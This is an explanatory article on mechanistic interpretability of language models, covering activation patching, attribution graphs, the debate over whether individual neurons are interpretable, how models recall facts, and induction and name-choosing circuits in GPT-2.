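The prompt still names Italy, but the model now gives "Paris" the higher probability, and patching the component closes 80% of the gap between the two runs. Patching a second component further along the same path might also close 80% of it, because the information about France passes through both, so the percentage doesn't necessarily measure a component's share of the computation.

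The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. The correct completion of both prompts is a capital, so a component that detects the need for a capital has nearly the same output in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. To find that component, a researcher would need a different pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is".

Patching every component separately takes a forward pass for each one, which is impractical when a large model has over a million neurons at every position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with output $a$ and a measure $m$, here the Paris-minus-Rome difference, the estimate is

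$$\text{effect of the patch}\approx(a_{\text{France}}-a_{\text{Italy}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the derivative taken in the Italy run. It multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the output, and a single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is good when the output responds roughly in a straight line. When an attention weight is already close to 1, for example, a small change does almost nothing and the slope is near zero, although replacing the underlying activity completely could change the answer. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two runs. Researchers can use these estimates to choose which components to patch or ablate for real.

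### From neurons to attribution graphs

Patching can locate an important component without showing what it represents. Neurons are the natural parts of an MLP layer to examine. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. But researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

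The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Using only pairs, 10,000 neurons could represent about 50 million concepts. The code becomes ambiguous when several concepts are active at once, since "cat" and "chair" together activate all three neurons, as do "cat" and "bread". It works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at any moment.

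If superposition is right, researchers have to separate the concepts mixed together in neurons' activity before they can interpret it. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to convert a model's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstruct the original activity from that list. Each entry in the list is a learned feature, and people can often recognise the concept that activates it.

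A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does to it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

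Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output $y^\ell$. The $W$ matrices are the transcoder's weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards the transcoder for reconstructing the MLP outputs and penalises it for activating many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

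The imitation is far from perfect. When the team replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with transcoder features, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

To study one answer, the researchers add an error node at each layer and position, which supplies the difference $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ between what the MLP computed on that prompt and what the features reconstructed. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the original output, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match doesn't show that the model used the same steps.

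Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, its contribution is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

and all the contributions to $t$ add up to its input before the threshold. An attribution graph draws the features, error nodes, prompt tokens and likely outputs as points, and these contributions as arrows between them.

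In one case, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promoted their first letters in the right places, and these features led to one that promoted "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affected the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. For the same reason, a graph for the France prompt could show information moving from "France" to "is", but not why an attention head attended to "France". The graph also doesn't show what produces the error nodes, since no arrows lead into them.

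Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the less influential parts. It typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group and label the remaining points, often hundreds of them, and test their interpretation by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes comes from this method, including the tests on the original model.

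### Tests of a proposed circuit

A proposed circuit for "Paris" might consist of ten attention heads and 200 neurons. The obvious test is whether it can produce the answer without the rest of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two scores in which $m$ is a logit difference averaged over many prompts:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

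$$\text{Completeness}=\frac{m(\text{rest})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

For $m(\text{circuit})$, they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, and for $m(\text{rest})$ they mean-ablate the circuit itself. $m(\text{nothing})$ is the result when they ablate everything. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the full model has a logit difference of 4, ablating everything gives 0, the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest alone gives 0.4. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

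Completeness matters because models can have backup components. If either of two heads can supply the information about France, a circuit with only one of them may be perfectly faithful, but ablating that circuit will leave the answer intact. The whole model trivially passes both tests, so a useful circuit must also be minimal, with no part that could be removed without making it worse. In practice, researchers often compare the faithfulness and completeness of circuits of different sizes.

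A circuit's high score applies only to the prompts, measure and type of ablation used in the test. A circuit that explains why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome" may leave out whatever made it name a city. More than one circuit may also pass the same test. Causal methods, too, can produce plausible explanations of random networks, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations and report how uncertain it is.

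### Are the neurons readable after all?

In 2023, the evidence against interpreting neurons directly looked strong. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published the same month, still reports a consensus that researchers must look beyond single neurons to sparse features.

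Finding learned features requires training a second network, which leaves errors that nobody can interpret. One concept may also split into several features. Arora and colleagues therefore tested whether neurons could be used instead in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the task of choosing the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had mostly examined the output of the MLP layer, where every number mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

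Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of learned features until the researchers replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. RelP calculates slopes in a version of the network whose nonlinear steps are replaced by straight-line approximations. With this method, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete in the original model. Verb agreement is an easy task, but when the model named the capital of the state containing a given city, the team also found small groups of neurons that represented the state.

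Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, makes a much broader claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which he had helped find the original examples. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detected a V shape they share.

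He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This is hard to explain by superposition, which should cause more mixing when a network has less room.

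Image models may not be a reliable guide, though. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If "cat" raises neurons 1 and 2 while "car" raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. So even if Cammarata is right that the famous examples don't show superposition, single neurons could still be the wrong units to study.

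Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side, can count as two poles with one job each. Another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audit counts and on what qualifies as one job.

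His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more systematic results in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, judging by which parts of the network drove them and which used their output. Written descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

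*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a detailed reply to the 2.9% figure. Goodfire had left untouched one group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons is readable, a person can't follow an explanation of one token that involves 286,000 of them.

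In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary prose might look different on invented patterns, gibberish or prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The reply calls for further tests and offers no evidence against the results, but the answer matters for explaining how a model handles an unfamiliar question.

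In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by what they output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, though it would seem polysemantic to someone looking only at what activates it. Using the Jacobian lens to read such outputs, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

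This makes neurons more useful for explaining answers, but it partly sidesteps the earlier worry, which was mostly about what makes neurons fire. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the network recognised that "John" was needed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports practical tests in which neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

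Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, the company has discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The essay did not convince several prominent researchers, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. They were responding to the October essay, before the researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published their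 November results.

The November results and Arora's are good evidence that neurons are worth studying directly, which avoids training a second network. They don't establish that superposition is absent. An MLP layer usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has numbers per position, so the neurons' outputs must overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron has a clear meaning. The two sides can at least test their explanations of a particular answer in the same way, by ablating neurons or learned features in the original model and seeing how the answer "Paris" is affected.

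Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

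## How does a model recall a fact?

A good language model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". That word isn't in the prompt, so the answer must come from the weights. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use this prompt to re-examine an account of factual recall that researchers developed mostly in 2022 and 2023.

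According to that account, attention heads in the early layers first copy information about "Angela" to the last token of the name, assumed here to be "Merkel". MLP layers at that position then add facts about the person, perhaps that she is German, a politician and a trained physicist. Meanwhile, the position of "is" receives the information that the prompt asks for a mother tongue, and later attention heads move the language there. When people say that a model "looks up" a fact, they usually mean that the MLP layers add it at the position of the name.

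### Where the name turns into facts

The main early evidence for the MLP stage came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record all the internal activity. In the second, they add random noise to the initial numbers for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the original residual stream at one position after one layer and let the model continue from there. The effect of that one state is

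$$\text{IE}=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, one state restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there brought back only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

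A restored state might help only by identifying the Space Needle, leaving the model still to find the city. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored states at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring states from higher layers mostly still did. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no such difference. In GPT-2 XL, then, the middle MLP layers had to process the name before the model could produce the city, so identifying the subject was not enough.

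*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the experiment in GPT-J, another open model. Attention in early layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token, probably because it combines the tokens of the subject's name, but freezing it did not change the main result.

Attention may contribute more to recall in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLP layers damaged the recall of associated facts in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also did substantial damage. The paper's second test severed only the layers with the most concentrated effects. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, severing MLP layers caused a drop of 84%, while severing attention layers caused a drop of only 8%. The researchers trust the blocking test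 more, but because the two tests disagree, it is hard to say how much of a fact Qwen's attention layers store.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind followed one kind of fact through all three stages. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players from a larger set because the model gave the correct sport for each a probability above 50%. They put an example about golf before each prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give.

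Google DeepMind replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked whether it still chose the right sport. Layers 0 and 1 mostly combine the parts of the name. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace those layers with a sum of one list of numbers for the first name and another for the surname, and the model lost only a modest amount of accuracy. The sport isn't easy to read from that sum, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" determines it alone.

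MLP layers 2 to 6 did most of the lookup. Ablating all the attention heads at the athlete's name from layer 2 onwards had only a slight effect, so these MLP layers could process the name without further information from other positions. By layer 6, a linear readout could identify the sport with about 90% accuracy.

The most important component in the last stage was a single attention head in layer 16, which reads the sport at the end of the name. The researchers built the readout from this head's weights and used it to replace everything the model does at the name from layer 16 onwards. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the attention heads and cut off the rest of the prompt, the simplified model still reached 94% if it kept enough MLP layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%.

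These results agree with the broader picture that Geva, Bastings and colleagues had drawn earlier in 2023, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by blocking attention between particular positions. They also agree with *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, in which Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that for many relations, an approximately linear step is enough to get from the name to the answer:

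$$\text{answer}\approx W_r s+b_r$$

Here $s$ is the residual stream at the last token of the name, and $W_r$ and $b_r$ depend only on the relation $r$. The same $W_r$ for "mother tongue" should therefore turn Merkel's $s$ into "German" and Bill Gates's into "English".

The team could read an athlete's sport fairly accurately even when Pythia had received only the athlete's name, so Pythia retrieves the sport whether or not the prompt calls for it. This suggests that models also retrieve attributes they don't need for the prompt, even in cases like the Merkel prompt, where "mother tongue" comes before the name and the MLP layers at "Merkel" could in principle retrieve only her language. A later step has to select the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

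### Many weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that this selection depends on several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer, rather than on one head fetching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mechanism adds 2 to the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "gladiator" because the prompt mentions the Colosseum, while another adds 2 to "Italy", "France" and "Spain" because the next word should be a country. Neither mechanism alone singles out "Italy", but together they give it 4 and the others 2, which makes "Italy" about seven times as probable as each of them.

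Chughtai and colleagues found that the heads in Pythia that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks for something else. This does not cause a wrong answer if other components raise the scores of the right kind of answer by more.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), found a similar division in GPT-2 Medium. When the model completed "The official language of France is", some heads attended to the subject and moved information about it to the end of the prompt, while others attended to the relation and promoted words connected with it. The team then removed every connection that seemed unimportant for a given kind of fact. The model kept over 70% of its performance with less than 10% of its connections.

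Yao and colleagues used a generous measure, counting an answer as correct if it was among the ten most probable tokens. Their circuit for people's native languages had only 92 connections. On people who weren't used to find the circuit, the full model had the right language in its top ten 50% of the time, while the circuit alone did 76% of the time. Because it outperformed the model, the circuit wasn't strictly reproducing what the model does. Yao and colleagues suspect that other components add noise in the full model. But a circuit that mostly promotes the names of common languages would also do well on a top-ten test, even if it had lost much of the information that distinguishes Merkel from Gates.

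### What happens inside the lookup

Nanda and colleagues had narrowed the search to five MLP layers to understand the mechanism inside them, but they could not work it out. Their first idea was that certain neurons recognise a full name in one step. Each neuron would respond to many names, each name would activate its own combination of neurons, and the neurons in that combination would together output everything the model knows about the person.

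If that were right, the neurons that affect recall of Michael Jordan's sport should also affect recall of other facts about him. The researchers disrupted the neurons one at a time and found little correlation between their effects on different facts. The MLP layers also depended on one another's outputs, so the lookup couldn't be a single step.

Their second idea was that the earlier of these layers scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, and later layers match the code to a sport. Scrambling would help keep the model from concluding that someone called Michael Duncan plays basketball just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. The model did represent "Michael Jordan" as more than a blend of other Michaels and other Jordans. But a pure code would contain no information about the sport, and the readout of the sport improved steadily through the layers that were supposed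 only to scramble names. Those layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. The team concluded that the strong form of the idea was false, but that a weaker form might be partly true.

One neuron in layer 5 fired more for baseball players and fed directly into the head that extracts the sport. Part of its effect was to amplify a baseball signal that was already there. On ordinary text, it also fired for other things, often related to sport.

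Nanda and colleagues argue that there may have been few meaningful intermediate steps to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone infer that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to store the two facts separately. A network that solves a problem by a general method should compute recognisable intermediate results, such as the carried digit in a sum. If it has only memorised a list, it may represent nothing meaningful except the name and an increasingly clear version of the answer. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers. These were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew exactly what the networks had learned.

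This is a good explanation of the failure, but it doesn't prove that nobody could do better. The researchers tested particular hypotheses and acknowledge that many others are possible. In a later review, Nanda called the project's results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

In Pythia, the steps that produced Michael Jordan's sport and those that produced other facts about him relied on largely different neurons. Simpler accounts of the MLP stage are still in use. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents an idealised case in which a single "Michael Jordan" feature becomes active and its outgoing weights directly encode the facts about him. This is roughly what a lookup should look like, and a sparse autoencoder may well find such a feature, but the idealised case omits most of what made the mechanism in Pythia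 hard to interpret.

### Editing a fact doesn't show where it was

If a fact is stored in an MLP layer, changing that layer should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations $k$, then multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ to produce its output $v$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is the key for a subject and $v$ is the stored information about it.

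To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers averaged the key over 50 short random texts followed by the name, which gave $k_*$. They then searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" without much changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. The new weights are

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

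Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that normally occur. Using $C$ to calculate the change makes it disturb other stored information as little as possible.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result alone is weak evidence about where facts are stored, because ordinary further training of one layer reached 99.6%. In a harder test with invented facts, ROME's edits worked across different wordings and mostly left facts about other subjects unchanged, while the other methods did well on only one of the two. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLP layers can store facts.

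Editing a layer can change a fact the model recalls even if that layer didn't store the original fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best layers to edit often differ from the ones causal tracing identifies. Someone who wants to change a model's answer about Merkel's mother tongue therefore can't rely on causal tracing to choose which layer to edit.

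This is less surprising given that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 5 that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer without changing layer 15's contribution. Nanda, discussing *Fact Finding*, describes ROME as inserting "louder" facts that drown out the old ones. Yao and colleagues likewise found that the edited information enters mainly at the edited layer, and that the usual attention heads then carry it to the end of the prompt.

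Something similar seems to happen when developers try to make a model forget. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### More than one route to "German"

Language models can also compensate for damage. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated components that normally contribute to an answer, other components made up for part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues (2022) had already found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to pick the right name from a sentence.

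Hochman and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy in how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B process the name itself. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly. Their procedure has two operations, which they call locking and isolating.

Locking shows how many layers the name has to pass through. The researchers take the residual stream at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and hold it fixed through all later layers, while the other positions run as usual. If the model still answers "German" when they lock after layer 9, but not any earlier, the name needs no processing beyond layer 9.

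Isolating shows which of the earlier layers the model can do without. The researchers record a second run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They then run the Merkel prompt again, but feed the initial numbers for her name into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activity from the Gates run. Any information that later words pick up from the skipped layers is then about Gates. In the researchers' illustration, the model still answers "German" after a jump to layer 4, but answers "English" after a jump to layer 5. From the output of layer 4, the next jump can go as far as layer 8. The search always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer, and the layers it lands on form a path.

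To look for a second path, they repeated the search but allowed it to end at any layer. The averages, with layers numbered from 0 and the initial numbers for the name counted as one step, were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the first path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
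| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The first path ends early, which fits the older account. Replacing Merkel's representation with another person's once the path is complete also fits it, since this destroyed the correct answer in more than 99% of cases in both models. But nearly every fact needed several layers, so it is hard to say that any single layer holds the fact. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the first paths used every layer up to the path's last.

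The finished representation of the name was also often not enough to recall the fact. When the researchers supplied it only to the layers after the path and filled all the earlier layers with the activity for the other person, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. Later positions evidently use information from the name while the model is still processing it, so the account's order, in which the MLP layers finish before attention collects the result, holds only for some facts.

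For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the first path to the end of the second and still get the right answer. They suggest that this explains the mismatch with editing, because an edit works at any step the fact has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not run any edits to test this.

The second paths are harder to interpret than the first. They appear when researchers feed the name into unusual layers, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses them in an ordinary run. Their depth also depends on the procedure. When the skipped layers received the latest representation of Merkel instead of Gates's activity, they ended at about layer 18 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen, though the number of steps hardly changed. The search could also easily miss other paths, because it tries only a few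 of the possible combinations.

### Is "lookup" still a fair description?

A fact spread over many neurons can still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap traced facts by switching neurons off and reading what each one adds to the residual stream. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. For Merkel, some might add "Germany" and others the names of languages. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths, much like the sums Chughtai and colleagues found.

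This contradicts *Fact Finding* less than it first seems to. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add once they are active, whereas Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the weights recognise a name.

"Lookup" is still a fair word for the task the weights perform when a fact is arbitrary. No rule leads from "Tim Duncan" to basketball, so training has to fit the weights to that pair. Merkel's mother tongue is less arbitrary, because her surname is spelled like many German names, and a model could get the answer right partly by guessing from the name.

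Describing fact recall as "lookup" is misleading if it suggests a single entry in one place that a researcher could find, read and replace. The description can also be trivially true, because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, anything that turns a limited set of names into outputs is equivalent to a table with one row per name, however it works inside. For the athletes in Pythia, researchers know the layers in which the sport becomes readable and the head that passes it on, but they still can't explain how the weights in between produce "basketball" for Tim Duncan.

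## How does a model use information given in the prompt?

A model has to recall Tim Duncan's sport from its weights, but many questions are about something the user has just written. If the user writes about an invented character called Alice who lives in Bangkok, the model can only answer "Where does Alice live?" by using attention heads to retrieve that information from the prompt.

### Repeating a sequence

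The best-understood case is a prompt that repeats an earlier sequence of tokens. Suppose a prompt contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and later ends with "D" and "urs" again. Two attention heads in different layers can then make the model predict "leys". The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "leys" records that "urs" came before it. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, works at the second "urs". Its query matches positions that record a preceding "urs", so it attends to "leys" and raises that token's logit.

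*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identified induction heads by running models on a random series of tokens that appeared twice. During the second appearance, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes it more probable as the next token. A long random series almost certainly doesn't occur in the training text, so the head must apply a rule that works for any pair of tokens.

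"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much each gained from having more text to draw on, by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads, which predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text, formed in the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

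Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the team also intervened. One-layer models had never shown the jump, presumably because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. The researchers changed the architecture so that each position's key included part of the previous position's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change performs the earlier head's function, and with it one-layer models also showed the jump. Ablating the induction heads in small models without MLP layers removed almost all the gain from longer text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and sometimes only 15 snapshots of training, so their suggestion that induction heads explain most of the gain there was much less certain.

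*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating induction heads in newer models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, on artificial token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

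### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In effect, they find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and copy the other one. An induction head would not help here because it would promote "the", the word that followed the earlier "to".

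The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards with a form of activation patching called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to one later component. This let them tell a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through other heads. The main groups were:

| Heads | Where they work | What they attend to | What they pass on |
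|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | The first "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | The second "John" | The first "John", or "went" just after it | Where the first "John" was |
| Suppression heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", whose logit they raise |

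The suppression heads (Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads) lower the logit of "John" indirectly, by changing the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend more to "Mary" and less to "John". Name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between the names depends on where they attend. An attribution graph that takes attention patterns as given would omit this step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended these graphs to explain attention patterns.

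The induction heads in this circuit help pass on the position of the first "John", instead of predicting the word after it as induction heads usually do. Wang and colleagues found that this position influenced the name-mover heads more than the name itself did. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) later corrected part of their account. The model seems to track whether a name comes before or after "and", rather than its exact position.

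The circuit also includes backup name movers and two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that the latter two heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of the test sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. The circuit alone kept 87% of that difference. Each head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% in some test, which supports minimality. To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether both still performed alike. This was a stricter test than the one Arora and colleagues later used. The two performed alike when the removed heads were a random group or a whole class. But a search for the worst groups found some that left their logit differences as much as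 3.09 apart, so the circuit lacks something that the full model can use.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Inserting a sentence about John did not have this effect.

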